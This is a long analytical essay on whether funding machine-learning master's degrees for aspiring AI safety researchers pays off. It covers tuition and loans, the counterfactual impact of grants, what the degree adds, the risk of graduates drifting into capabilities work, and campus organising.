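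The government's Postgraduate Master's Loan lets British students borrow up to £13,206 for courses that start from August 2026, regardless of income. EU nationals with settled or pre-settled status in Britain may also qualify. The loan would cover just over half of the home fee for Imperial's machine-learning course. At Cambridge, a home student with the full loan would still need about £21,400 for fees and living costs. A software engineer with two years' savings might well be able to cover that. An overseas student at Cambridge would need £63,087 and couldn't get the loan.

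Paying for the degree was easier for American students until July 2026, because a federal scheme called Grad PLUS let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of attendance. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 closed Grad PLUS to new borrowers and limited most graduate students to $20,500 a year in federal loans, and $100,000 in total. Students on professional degrees such as medicine and law can borrow more, and some students who had already borrowed for their course keep the old terms for a while. For a new student at Carnegie Mellon, the federal loan would cover 21 per cent of a year's costs, leaving about $75,500. Private lenders may supply the rest, but they look at credit history and often want a co-signer, so family money matters more than it did. A grant is now more likely to determine whether an American student without family money can attend.

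Scholarships are usually worth applying for, but many cover only part of the bill. Imperial offers overseas students on its AI master's £15,000, which is less than a third of the 2027 fee. Mastersportal lists an excellence scholarship at ETH Zurich worth CHF 12,000, with a deadline of 30 November 2026. Carnegie Mellon University has a programme for science and engineering graduate students who are US citizens, permanent residents or DACA recipients (people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation). Its deadline for entry in autumn 2026 was in January. An applicant who applies to an AI safety funder in the spring may be too late for all of these, and the funder should ask whether she applied for any.

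Some employers pay for degrees, often on condition that the employee studies part-time or stays for a year or two afterwards. That doesn't suit our applicant, who wants to leave her job. Family help can be much larger and is harder for a funder to see. Two applicants may report the same savings even though one has parents who would pay the rest of the cost if asked.

Low tuition doesn't remove the need for money, either. According to the University of Zurich's *What is the cost of studying a Master's program in Zurich?*, students from outside Europe must prove that they have CHF 21,000 when they enter Switzerland. A grant of about $26,000 could allow someone to take up a place on a nearly free course that they would otherwise have to turn down.

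The rise in Swiss fees offers a little evidence on how students respond to price. Swissinfo's *Higher Swiss university fees fails to put off foreign students* reports that about as many foreign students enrolled at ETH Zurich after fees tripled as in the year before. However, the increase was only CHF 2,920 a year, roughly a tenth of what they already spent to live and study there, and some people may have stayed away while others took their places. This suggests that a small grant towards a cheap degree would rarely change whether someone enrols, but it doesn't show how a $75,000 shortfall would affect that decision.

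### A student who would have enrolled anyway

Suppose the mathematics graduate is British and has a place at Cambridge, where she needs about £34,600 for the year. Without a grant, she would borrow £13,200 from the government, spend £12,000 of savings, get £4,000 from her parents and earn the remaining £5,400 by tutoring. At £20 an hour after tax, she would have to work 270 hours, or nearly seven hours a week for forty weeks.

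If a funder pays the whole £34,600, she takes the same course with the same classmates and graduates with the same degree. She has no loan, she keeps her savings, and her parents keep their £4,000. During the year, the only change is that she no longer tutors. The funder has therefore spent about £128 for each hour it freed, when a grant of £5,400 would have freed the same hours.

Those hours could still matter. In an interview with Imperial College London, one graduate of its AI master's said the intense workload left him little spare time. A student on a similar course who also tutors seven hours a week might drop the reading group first, or write a weaker thesis. Having no debt could also matter later, if it lets her accept a modest salary at a safety charity over a much higher one at a technology company. The funder should judge the grant by these benefits, not by the value of the whole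 degree.

The same graduate shows how easily a funder could claim too much credit. He decided to work on AI alignment after reading about it, and took a research job on machine-learning safety at the University of York before starting his master's at Imperial. There he proposed his own alignment project, stayed for a PhD and later ran a reading group on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. If a funder had paid his master's fees, it could have reported that its grant produced both a researcher and a recruiter. He doesn't mention who paid them, but he was already committed to the problem and was choosing among several master's courses when he applied.

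A funder will rarely know for certain whether an applicant would enrol without a grant, but it can roughly estimate the probability. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she would enrol anyway, ten such grants produce about three extra students, and each extra student costs about £115,000 instead of £34,600. At 20 per cent, the cost per extra student falls to about £43,000. Neither figure counts the benefits of free time or lower debt. The difference between the two figures is larger than the gap between most of the universities' fees, so finding out about an applicant's other options can save a funder more than steering her to a cheaper course.

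### Which students lack other funding

The same problem came up in an argument over whether funders should offer scholarships for PhDs in AI safety. A supporter pointed out that funders had already backed doctoral students at Oxford, a research scholars' programme at the university's Future of Humanity Institute (since closed), a couple of master's students and a few independent researchers. He thought safety-minded PhD students around the world were not much weaker on average than these groups, so if the existing grants were worthwhile, a few open scholarships should be too. He added that students with their own funding could negotiate for the best supervisor and the most freedom to choose their topic.

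He expected critics to object that the students who still needed money would be the ones universities had declined to fund (adverse selection), so he proposed paying only for students admitted to a top-ten university. He preferred funding students directly to giving professors the money and letting them choose, because he thought an interested student was one of the best ways to interest a professor in a new topic. He also thought that reading about a hundred applications a year would be little work compared with the research three extra PhD students could do in five years.

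The strongest reply was that good PhD candidates rarely go without funding, especially in the United States. Bringing their own money might not give them much more freedom either, because students get more help when they work on something that excites their supervisor. The same critic noted that master's students, people early in their careers and independent researchers are less likely than PhD students to have other funding. Someone else guessed that funding accounted for only about 15 per cent of the value of the Oxford schemes. An Open Philanthropy employee objected that most of its PhD fellows were not early-career safety researchers, and that a large pool may be much weaker than a small group chosen from it.

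The supporter conceded the point about the Open Philanthropy fellows but defended the rest of his argument. He said that students could choose supervisors who already cared about safety, and that he was proposing at most three scholarships a year. Even if most students had funding, he thought the quality of the few without it was what mattered. He still preferred PhD students to master's students because they need less supervision, produce more publishable work and are more likely to stay in AI safety.

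Nobody in this exchange had data on how many good students lacked money, or what they did next. But the point about alternative funding strengthens the case for funding master's degrees. A machine-learning PhD place at a leading American university normally comes with a stipend, so a candidate without one is unusual and a funder should ask why. Master's students commonly pay their own way, so if the mathematics graduate has an offer but no scholarship, that is only weak evidence against her, and adverse selection is less of a worry.

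The argument about the time spent selecting students applies less well to taught master's degrees. Three PhD students might do fifteen years of research between them, while three master's students would do a few months each. A funder would spend the same time assessing applications but get much less research, unless the degree led the students to safety work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

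## What the degree changes for the student

A master's in machine learning could improve the mathematics graduate's prospects in five ways. She would learn technical skills, do some supervised research, and gain a credential that universities and some employers recognise. She would also meet people who might later work with her or recommend her. If she came from abroad, she might gain the right to live and work near the organisations she hopes to join. Few applicants lack all five, and there is usually a cheaper way to get any one of them, so a funder needs to know which ones a particular student lacks.

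### Technical skill

Most technical safety jobs involve experiments on existing AI models, so applicants must be able to write and debug machine-learning code. 80,000 Hours reports a rough test for engineering posts on Google DeepMind's safety team. The team said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. At 40 hours a week, 300 hours is less than two months' work. A candidate could pass this test without a degree in the subject, though it dates from 2022 or earlier, before AI systems could write much of the code.

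Newcomers from mathematics tend to overestimate how much theory they need first. Ngo (2023) says in *AGI safety career advice* that people can start research on neural networks with first-year undergraduate mathematics and learn the rest as they go, and that coding is a much more important prerequisite. Our applicant already has the mathematics and two years of programming. GabeM recommends in *ML Safety Research Advice* taking one or two courses and then doing many small research projects, and warns that it is easy to keep taking courses when projects would teach more. On Imperial's machine-learning master's, our applicant would take six to twelve modules.

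Rogers-Smith (2022) argues in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* that universities are also a poor place to learn engineering, because classmates are unlikely to be excellent engineers and supervisors rarely put much effort into teaching students to write better code. GabeM expects engineering skill to matter less as AI systems improve, and describes a friend who hadn't studied computer science but got into MATS in 2023 and used GPT-4 to write most of the code for their experiments. GabeM still thinks researchers need to understand the fundamentals to decide which experiments to run.

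The cheap substitute for a degree is to take free online courses and then reproduce published papers. 80,000 Hours caution that many people find it hard to learn alone, without structure or a mentor. An applicant who has studied this way for six months and stalled may therefore gain more from a degree than one who has never tried. But the funder should first ask whether a few months on a structured course would solve the same problem.

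### Supervised research and the route to a PhD

Research judgement is harder to learn alone than engineering. Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, thinks strong software engineers can usually learn to turn research ideas into working models. Choosing research directions takes much longer to learn, and people usually learn it by working with experienced researchers.

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan explain in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* why a mentor makes a difference. A student can easily spend six months testing an idea before finding out that it was bad. An experienced researcher can often tell in a meeting and explain why, so the student gets feedback on an idea every week. They suggest that most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. That comes to about nine hours over a four-month thesis project, which a taught master's could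 provide if the supervisor keeps the appointments.

Career guides recommend a master's mainly as a way to get research experience before a PhD. 80,000 Hours tell readers to choose a research master's, because most machine-learning master's degrees mainly prepare students for industry. Gleave gives the same warning, especially about American degrees. Both think an internship in a machine-learning research group is at least as good, although Gleave says internships are usually harder to get. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gleave reviewed the 80,000 Hours guide and Rogers-Smith copied some advice from Gleave.

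A master's can even make PhD admission harder. Gleave says PhD programmes expect applicants with a master's to have significant research experience, including some publications. He considers publications and recommendation letters far more important than very high grades, and thinks a candidate without a publication is extremely unlikely to get into a top-five programme. If the mathematics graduate spent a year getting excellent marks but published nothing, universities would hold her to a higher standard, though her application would be little stronger.

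The timing of a one-year course makes this worse. American PhD programmes commonly close applications in December, and Rogers-Smith points out that papers published after an application is submitted don't count. A student who started at Cambridge in October 2027 would have to apply after about two months, long before writing her thesis, or wait until December 2028. If she waited, she would start the PhD in autumn 2029 and finish between 2033 and 2035.

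People disagree about whether such a long route makes sense. Gleave and colleagues think a PhD should be the default for people who want to lead research, but not for engineers, who learn faster on a good team. They also say a PhD looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within about five years. 80,000 Hours think the timing of that change matters less than how well a PhD suits the student, partly because students can do useful safety research during it. That argument is weaker for a taught master's, because students spend most of the year on courses.

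Francis Rhys Ward's interview with Imperial College London shows how a master's can work well. Ward, the graduate described earlier who chose alignment before applying and stayed for a PhD, had a mathematics degree from Cardiff. He picked Imperial partly because the course lasted one year, was in London, and didn't require much computer science. The course also let students choose their own projects. For his thesis, he tried to combine formal methods of argument with a common technique that trains AI systems on people's judgements, and he later published a paper on it.

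Ward says proposing his own project helped him become more independent, but that his ideas were "not particularly good" and a better-defined project would have had advantages. Rogers-Smith advises beginners to work on something their supervisor finds interesting, because students who pursue their own ideas usually get less mentoring. He tells them not to worry yet about whether the topic helps with alignment. A funder that insists on a safety thesis could therefore leave a student with worse supervision. However, Gleave and colleagues warn that academic training does little to teach people to judge whether a result would matter for safety. The student would have to learn that somewhere else, perhaps from workshops or a safety organisation.

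A funded research internship might provide the same experience for much less money. 80,000 Hours suggests that students tell professors when they have their own funding. Six months' living costs at Cambridge are about £7,400, roughly a fifth of what a home student needs for the master's there. But professors get many requests from strangers, so the applicant would need an introduction or a very well-informed email. Enrolled students have an easier time because they can approach the PhD students and staff around them.

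University places do have one advantage over places at safety organisations. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a PhD in Germany, points out that a PhD student may displace someone with no interest in AI safety. A safety organisation would otherwise have filled the post with another safety researcher. A funded master's student may also displace someone with no interest in the field.

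### What the credential is worth

The certificate matters most outside technical safety organisations. GabeM notes that British and European PhDs may require a master's. Ngo thinks short master's degrees can speed up a move into mid-career policy jobs, where even a little recognised AI expertise helps. According to the forum discussion *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work?*, 80,000 Hours recommends machine learning as one option for people entering American AI policy, alongside security studies, international relations and public policy. One participant had paid for a master's before learning that the Civil Service funds them for employees who can make a reasonable business case. A student heading for government might therefore be able to have her employer pay for the degree later.

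*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* claims that machine learning and AI safety care very little about credentials, and notes that the heads of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees. The *AI safety researcher career review* describes Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. But he had been good enough to get into Stanford, and he was hired well before thousands of people were competing for fellowships. Rogers-Smith's guide, in a passage adapted from the researcher Rohin Shah, counts ten people in April 2022 who led research without a PhD and clearly deserved funding. Since most research leads have PhDs, these cases show that talented people can manage without one, but not that an average applicant could.

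MATS has published several figures on the education of its applicants and participants, which offer a rough check on how much a master's helps.

| Group | Bachelor's as highest degree | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to the sixth programme | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Applicants to the ninth programme | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| Participants, winter 2023–24 | Not given | 17% | 10% |
| Past participants who answered a survey | 40% | 40% | 20% |

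The applicant figures come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the others from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* and *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. If a master's gave people a large advantage, it should be much more common among participants than among applicants, but neither comparison clearly shows this. A smaller share of winter participants than of applicants had a master's, but 48 per cent of those participants were still studying, and MATS may have classified unfinished degrees differently in its applicant data. Some past participants may also have finished a master's after leaving. These figures all concern one fellowship and don't show whether a master's helps people get jobs, but they suggest that many people get into a very competitive programme without one.

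### Contacts and the right to stay

Because safety employers rely so heavily on joint work and trusted references, who the student meets could matter more than what she studies. In MATS's 2025 survey of past participants, 32 of the 106 people analysed credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference, though people who reply to such surveys tend to be the engaged and successful ones. A fellowship is also full of safety researchers, whereas a master's would offer similar contacts only if some of the staff or students were already connected to the field.

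Ward praised his classmates and recalled many evenings talking about AI with them in the postgraduate bar. Such friendships might lead to a research collaboration or a job at a technology company. A thesis supervisor whom safety researchers know would help more with getting a safety job, but a professor they don't know could still write the reference letter that gets a student into a PhD programme.

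Anyone who lives near other safety researchers can make contacts without enrolling in a master's degree. GabeM recommends local AI safety groups, part-time research programmes, and writing to people who have posted online about similar interests. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 63 per cent of responding alumni said they had met a research collaborator through the fellowship. An engineer who already lives in London could try all of this while keeping her salary.

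Getting into AI safety work is much harder for someone who lives far from the field and can't easily move. 80,000 Hours says the work is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with some opportunities in cities such as Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston. If so, Carnegie Mellon is well located, in Pittsburgh, and Cambridge and the London universities are in or near one of the two main centres. Lausanne is cheaper for the funder but isn't among the cities listed, so an EPFL graduate might have to move again and get another visa.

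Britain and the United States have let many foreign graduates stay for a limited time to work, which can give a student time to find a job before she needs an employer to sponsor her. The terms change, so a funder should check what the student could do after the course as well as whether she can get a student visa. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* acknowledges that visa problems rule out many jobs for some people and can make several years of stable PhD employment attractive. A master's offers a similar benefit for a shorter time. Remote work is the cheapest substitute, and a fellowship may bring someone to London or Berkeley for twelve weeks, but neither gives her the right to stay. For a strong applicant from a country with few AI employers, the chance to stay and work could be the main reason to fund a degree.

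### A mathematician and an engineer on the same course

A mathematics graduate and someone who had built machine-learning systems at a company for five years would get very different things from the same degree.

| Possible effect | Mathematics graduate new to machine learning | Experienced machine-learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | A large gain, but she could get much of it from a few courses and practice | A small gain, since her colleagues are probably better engineers than her classmates |
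| Supervised research | Useful if the thesis is substantial | The main reason to go, if she wants to choose research directions |
| Credential | Helps with some PhDs and policy jobs | Adds little unless a PhD programme requires it |
| Contacts | Perhaps her first in machine learning | New contacts in academia, though she already has some in industry |
| Right to work | Depends on her nationality | Depends on her nationality, but an employer is more likely to sponsor her |

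MATS, a selective fellowship, weighed these strengths when it scored applicants for its summer 2026 programme. For experimental research, it gave half the marks for research skills, 35 per cent for technical execution and 15 per cent for soft skills. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score and mathematics a fifth, so they were worth 17.5 per cent and 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the topics she wanted to work on. A good thesis in pure mathematics would therefore lose 40 per cent of its marks, while a machine-learning thesis on a related topic would keep most or all of them.

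By this measure, both women should look for supervised machine-learning research. The mathematics graduate needs some courses first, but probably not a full year of them. The engineer could skip the courses, so she would be better off with a research internship or, if she wants to lead a team and can accept the pay cut, a PhD. Theoretical safety research is the main exception. 80,000 Hours think people with a very strong mathematics background will probably be a good fit for it, though it offers fewer jobs. A machine-learning master's wouldn't be the obvious preparation for that work.

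### Why the success of funded students proves little

A large share of funded students could end up in safety jobs even if the grants did almost nothing, because the funder chose the strongest applicants. Suppose 100 people apply, the funder picks 20, and 13 of them end up in safety jobs, compared with 16 of the 80 it rejected. The success rate is 65 per cent for funded students and 20 per cent for the rest. But if 12 of the 20 would have found safety jobs without a grant, the funder has added one researcher. If all 20 were overseas students at Cambridge, at $88,500 each, adding that researcher cost $1.77 million.

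This is selection bias because the funder chose people who were already more likely to succeed. Ward and Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford master's student, both did well after their degrees, but people who start with records like theirs often do well.

Asking students what the grant changed only partly solves the problem. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68 per cent of past participants had published alignment research during or since the fellowship, and 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" can mean anything from a slight chance to a substantial one, and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit.

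A funder would learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. It would score all the applicants, fund them in order until the money ran out, and follow everyone near the cut-off for several years. Small differences in score are mostly noise, so the last person funded and the first person rejected should be about equally able. If the winners do much better, the grant is probably the reason. Drawing lots among the borderline applicants would give an even cleaner comparison.

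The comparison shows the effect only on borderline applicants, who may benefit more than the best ones because they have fewer other offers. Some near-winners will find the money elsewhere and take the degree anyway, so the comparison measures the effect of the grant rather than the effect of the degree, though the grant's effect is more useful for the funder's decision.

It also needs about 100 students on each side of the line to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share who reach safety jobs. A national science fellowship with thousands of applicants can reach those numbers, but a fund that pays for one or two master's degrees a year can't. Results from national fellowships would also apply only partly to master's funding, because many of those fellowships support PhD students who already have a place and could get a stipend from their university.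 For these students, the award may affect their freedom to choose a topic more than whether they study at all.

### Graduates who go into capabilities work

Becoming good at machine learning makes a student more useful both to safety organisations and to companies that want more powerful models, and her thesis and classmates could equally lead her to a job at either. 80,000 Hours says that the leading AI companies are probably the best places to become a good machine-learning engineer, but warns that working there carries some risk of doing harm.

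The harm depends on the employer. Gleave argues that engineers who build a company's research tools tend to speed up everything it does. He thinks this is good at a company focused on beneficial AI and probably close to neutral at one that mainly builds applications. He thinks it could do more harm than good at a company that is trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities but lacks a strong commitment to safety. As with safety jobs, though, the student's effect is only the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done.

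AI jobs, including safety research, often pay better than other technology jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. It puts the median pay of a Bay Area software engineer in 2020 at $222,000, a figure too old to use for today's salaries. If a company pays its safety and capabilities staff similarly, money gives a graduate little reason to prefer one team over the other. But 80,000 Hours expects safety researchers to earn less at universities than at companies. Gleave and colleagues warn that people who leave a company for a PhD take a massive pay cut, and suggest living on a strict budget beforehand.

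Debt makes the lower-paid job harder to accept. Suppose a student borrows the whole $192,700 for Carnegie Mellon. If a job at a small charity left her $20,000 a year for repayments, she would need nearly ten years to clear the debt, even without interest. A company job that left her $60,000 a year would clear it in just over three. A grant removes the debt, but she would still give up $40,000 a year by choosing the charity. Safety posts also attract many applicants, so a graduate who means to work on safety could take a capabilities job after several months of rejections.

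Rogers-Smith fears that people will spend a couple of years building skills and then never move to the most valuable alignment work they could do, because they can easily convince themselves that their current job is helping. He thinks this can happen even at companies that claim to focus on safety.

MATS's figures suggest that most of the people it trains stay in AI safety. In its 2026 call for applicants, MATS says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In an earlier survey of past participants, 3.7 per cent said they were working on capabilities. Respondents described their own work, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. In the 2025 survey, 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from the latest group counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company. The two categories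 must overlap almost completely, so a funder can't tell from them how many people do safety research.

Retention is likely to be lower after a master's than after MATS. MATS participants have already chosen safety work, and they spend the programme with mentors and colleagues who do it. A master's student spends a year with people who mostly have other plans, and may hear far more about jobs at technology companies than about safety research. This might not affect a student who was already as committed as Ward, but the risk is greater for someone who became interested in AI safety a few months before applying.

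Defenders of capabilities jobs reply that people can move to safety later, with better skills and more influence. They are partly right. Gleave says that people with some experience find it easy to move between teams and companies. One person who had been through MATS joined a capabilities team at a large AI company and transferred to safety projects as soon as possible. That example shows that the move is possible, but the person already wanted to make it, whereas Rogers-Smith is concerned about people who could move but stop wanting to.

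Employees might also improve a company's practices without changing teams. Ngo says leading AI companies are often willing to adopt safety proposals that don't conflict strongly with their capabilities work. In his view, they usually lack someone to work out the steps and lead the effort, and telling them to care more about safety rarely works. This supports the case for an experienced engineer who knows how to get things done in a large organisation, but a recent graduate would seldom have the standing to lead one of these efforts. Ngo's claim also doesn't cover proposals that would seriously slow the company down.

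The runner-up for her job might well have written nearly the same code while caring less about safety. Her main contribution would then be her influence, if she used it. A funder shouldn't treat a capabilities job as a delayed success just because she says she will move to safety work later. It would be more reassuring if she had already turned down a well-paid job to work on safety, or had led a specific safety improvement at a previous employer.

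## What a funded student can do for AI safety on campus

The mathematics graduate has promised to run a weekly AI safety reading group. She could also talk to classmates one at a time, teach a workshop, start a research project with other students, or persuade a professor to supervise safety topics. She would have perhaps 90 hours for all of this on a one-year course, so she would have to choose among these activities.

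The most detailed evidence comes from the student-run AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv) covers 2024–25, and *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues) covers the year after. Both accounts are frank about failures, but the group's organizers wrote them. The group had about ten volunteers, and the organizers call 2025–26 an outlier year, so one master's student should expect to achieve much less.

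### Five activities and what each one takes

The hours below are estimates for a student working mostly alone.

| Activity | People reached | Her time | Result a funder could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | About 15 classmates | 20 hours | Someone asks to meet again, or applies for a course or fellowship |
| Reading group | 12 at the start, perhaps 6 at the end | 34 hours | Who finishes, and what they do in the following year |
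| Technical workshop | About 20 people, once | 25 hours | Working code, and anyone who carries on alone |
| Joint research project | 2 to 4 students | 80 hours or more | A finished paper or write-up |
| Persuading a supervisor | 1 to 3 professors, and later their students | 20 hours | Safety topics on next year's list of thesis projects |

Georgia Tech's organisers think one-to-one conversations are probably the tool that student groups neglect most. The group's leaders hold about four a week with newcomers, or roughly 120 in a 30-week academic year. They name three major successes, at least one from an earlier year. In one, Yixiong met Parv over dinner and quickly recruited him as an organiser. Parv later did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Another was already doing research when they met him, so the conversation probably made less difference.

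A single conversation is rarely enough. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, remembers older students in Harvard's group repeatedly reminding him to apply for things. After talking to fifteen classmates once, the mathematics graduate might do better to keep in touch with the best three than to keep looking for new people.

The introductory course at Georgia Tech is essentially a reading group, with 90-minute meetings for six weeks. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20 per cent of participants became engaged members, though over 90 per cent of engaged members and organisers had taken the course. The following year, technical groups lost about half their members by the end, while policy groups kept 85 per cent. If our applicant starts a technical group with 12 classmates, she should expect about six at the last meeting and at most two who stay involved.

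A funded student may be able to reduce dropout from an introductory AI safety course. *AI Safety University Organizing* collects the views of organisers from 13 groups, about 15 of whom voted on a list of claims at a workshop. They voted nine to two for doing the reading during meetings, because many people don't do it at home, and by the same margin for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. A single master's class may have too few interested people to be that selective, but a 15-minute application form would discourage some who were going to drop out anyway.

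As a graduate student, she would have an advantage over undergraduate organisers in recruiting other graduate students. The 13 groups found graduate students hard to attract, especially if none already helped to run the group. But at Georgia Tech, master's students made 99 of the 359 applications to the introductory courses in 2025–26 and got 52 of the 169 places. Some may have been studying online, since the university has a very large online master's in computer science. Yixiong and Parv prefer graduate students to most undergraduates because many graduate students only need to change their research topic, while a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to learn the technical skills.

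Teaching those skills over several weeks has gone badly at Georgia Tech. In spring 2025, organisers there started study groups based on ARENA, a programme that trains alignment research engineers. Eight people joined in the first months, and most planned to become safety researchers. By July 2026 about 40 people had taken part, but only two still worked with the campus group, and the organisers had given up on the format. They now run single workshops of two or three hours, one of which drew 22 people. They say this achieves similar results for motivated students at much lower cost, although the study groups' results were a low standard to match. Our applicant would have to debug other people's machine-learning code in such a workshop, so she should wait until her second term.

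Research projects take the most time. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative sorted students into teams, gave them ideas and had organisers mentor them. It expects two of the six projects to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. Participants blamed a lack of time. The organisers also encouraged people who had finished the course to try a short research sprint and offered to help them find an outside mentor, but none of these people did a project independently.

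An organiser at the University of Chicago told Yixiong and Parv that projects there had gone well when experienced organisers managed them and outsiders gave some advice. But a new master's student isn't an experienced research manager. A project would also take up nearly all her organising time, unless the project was her thesis. If a classmate chose a related thesis topic, the two of them could share code and perhaps a supervisor, and the hours would count towards their degrees.

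Getting a supervisor interested in AI safety takes fewer hours than a project but more knowledge. In 2024–25, Georgia Tech's organisers knew of no professors who were actively interested in AI safety. The next year they met about eight new ones. These meetings led to several projects, a free conference room, and verbal promises from at least six professors to contribute to a research centre. The professors may not keep these promises, but professors stay at a university long after a master's student leaves, and one who supervised one safety thesis a year would reach ten students in a decade.

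Some staff are already interested. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes a lot of untapped interest in AI policy among staff and students at George Washington University. At the University of Buenos Aires, one member of staff emailed students on behalf of a new group and came to most of its meetings. The mathematics graduate would probably do better to look for a safety question within a professor's existing work than to ask the professor to change fields.

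### A calendar for one year

Courses differ, but this example calendar is for an 11-month British master's that starts in early October, with exams in late spring and a thesis over the summer.

| Weeks | What the course requires | What she could organise | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Arrival and choosing modules | Meeting classmates and any existing group | 4 |
| 3–10 | Autumn teaching | Two weeks of recruiting, then a six-week reading group | 40 |
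| 11–15 | Coursework deadlines and winter break | Nothing | 0 |
| 16–23 | Spring teaching | More conversations, then a workshop or meetings with professors | 40 |
| 24–33 | Coursework, revision and examinations | Nothing | 0 |
| 34–47 | Thesis | Handing over to someone else | 6 |

This gives her 16 proper weeks of organising, at five hours a week. She would probably have less time if she wants to start an American PhD straight after the master's, because she would be writing applications while running the reading group. She would also be leading discussions about AI safety after only a month of studying machine learning. She could wait until spring, but by then some classmates may have chosen thesis topics or accepted jobs.

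The application dates for outside help don't suit her either. Kairos runs Pathfinder, which gives student organisers mentors and money. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, applications closed on 28 July and the programme began on 7 August. If the dates were the same a year later, a new student would have to apply two months before reaching campus. An earlier round listed on the Pathfinder website closed on 23 November, when the first term is mostly over.

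Kairos offers each campus group $500 to start, more money once the group has a budget, and stipends for some graduate organisers (*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). A degree funder therefore needn't pay for food and printing, but should ask whether the student will also get a stipend for the organising she has promised in return for her tuition.

A PhD student could do far more. At five hours a week for 30 weeks a year, she would have 600 hours over four years or 750 over five. She could run the reading group for several intakes, drop what didn't work, and help supervise master's students' projects. She would also still be on campus when an undergraduate she met in her first year was ready to take over.

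A paid organiser would cost much less per hour. Kairos (2026) is hiring staff to support university groups, with salaries starting at $105,000, and plans to fund regional organisers who each look after several groups. At 1,840 hours a year, that starting salary comes to about $57 an hour before overheads. At that rate, the mathematics graduate's 90 hours are worth about $5,100, or 6 per cent of what an overseas student needs for a year at Cambridge. She might reach people a paid outsider couldn't, because she would attend the same lectures and have the same deadlines. That could easily double the value of her hours, but they would still be worth only a small part of the grant.

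### When the student leaves

An undergraduate organiser can hand a group to friends in the year below, but most of the people a one-year master's student knows best would graduate when she does. Before her examinations, she would need to find an undergraduate, a PhD student or a member of staff to take over. At Harvard, undergraduates took over the group. Wu joined in his first year, when seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall, and became director after older students graduated.

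Yixiong and Parv expect a group to achieve more after its current leaders leave than while they run it, so they recommend writing instructions for every repeated task and keeping a list of contacts. The group also needs someone willing to take over. 80,000 Hours warns that student groups easily fall apart without strong organisers, and notes that most Pathfinder participants so far have gone on to research roles instead of field-building.

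A funded student could solve most of this by joining an established group. Many highly ranked universities already have one, including Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. An established group may still need her help. Georgia Tech's turned away several people it considered great applicants in autumn 2025 because it lacked capacity. One more discussion leader could have given a dozen of the rejected applicants a place, using the group's existing room, reading list and mailing lists. She could also start something for graduate students, such as a reading group. Georgia Tech's has about five regulars and has produced one research project.

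A student could make a bigger difference by starting a group on a campus without one. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and lists Johns Hopkins, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania among those without one. It also warns that founders, who usually work alone, give up a lot of time and have to become known as the AI safety person on campus. A student might manage this during a two-year degree, but on a one-year degree she would probably be leaving just as the group became easier to run.

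### From attendance to changed careers

Attendance at talks doesn't show whether anyone's plans changed. Georgia Tech's talks in spring 2026 drew a median of about 45 people in person. The organisers thought some of the talks were too technical for the audience, and they don't report how many listeners did anything afterwards.

Placements are more informative. More than 15 of the group's members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in 2025–26, when it gave out 169 places on its introductory courses. These figures don't give a success rate for the courses, because some of those who found placements were organisers or had joined in earlier years. A fellowship may also last only a few months. The organisers say that nearly everyone who did well had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the group may have found people who were already trying to enter the field, and helped them do so sooner.

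At Georgia Tech's rate of 9 per cent, a reading group of 12 would produce about one placement. The estimate based on BlueDot's online courses was one career for every five groups of 15. The BlueDot estimate seems more realistic for a student working alone, because Georgia Tech had a team that could refer promising people to opportunities and follow up with them for several years.

The Coefficient Giving survey in which most people credited a field-building project is also the best-known evidence that university groups matter. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 82 of the 329 people surveyed in 2023, who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, more than named any other influence. But Bergal notes that her team found some respondents through organisations that do this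 kind of recruiting, and that respondents may have thought of projects Coefficient Giving funds because it was asking the questions. The answers also mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many of these groups promoted effective altruism in general. And because the survey left out people who drifted away, we can't tell whether the 82 were one in 20 of those who joined such groups or one in 1,000.

Influences also overlap. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, credits the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but also a novel he read at 14, a summer camp, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. Giving each of these full credit for his career would count him five times.

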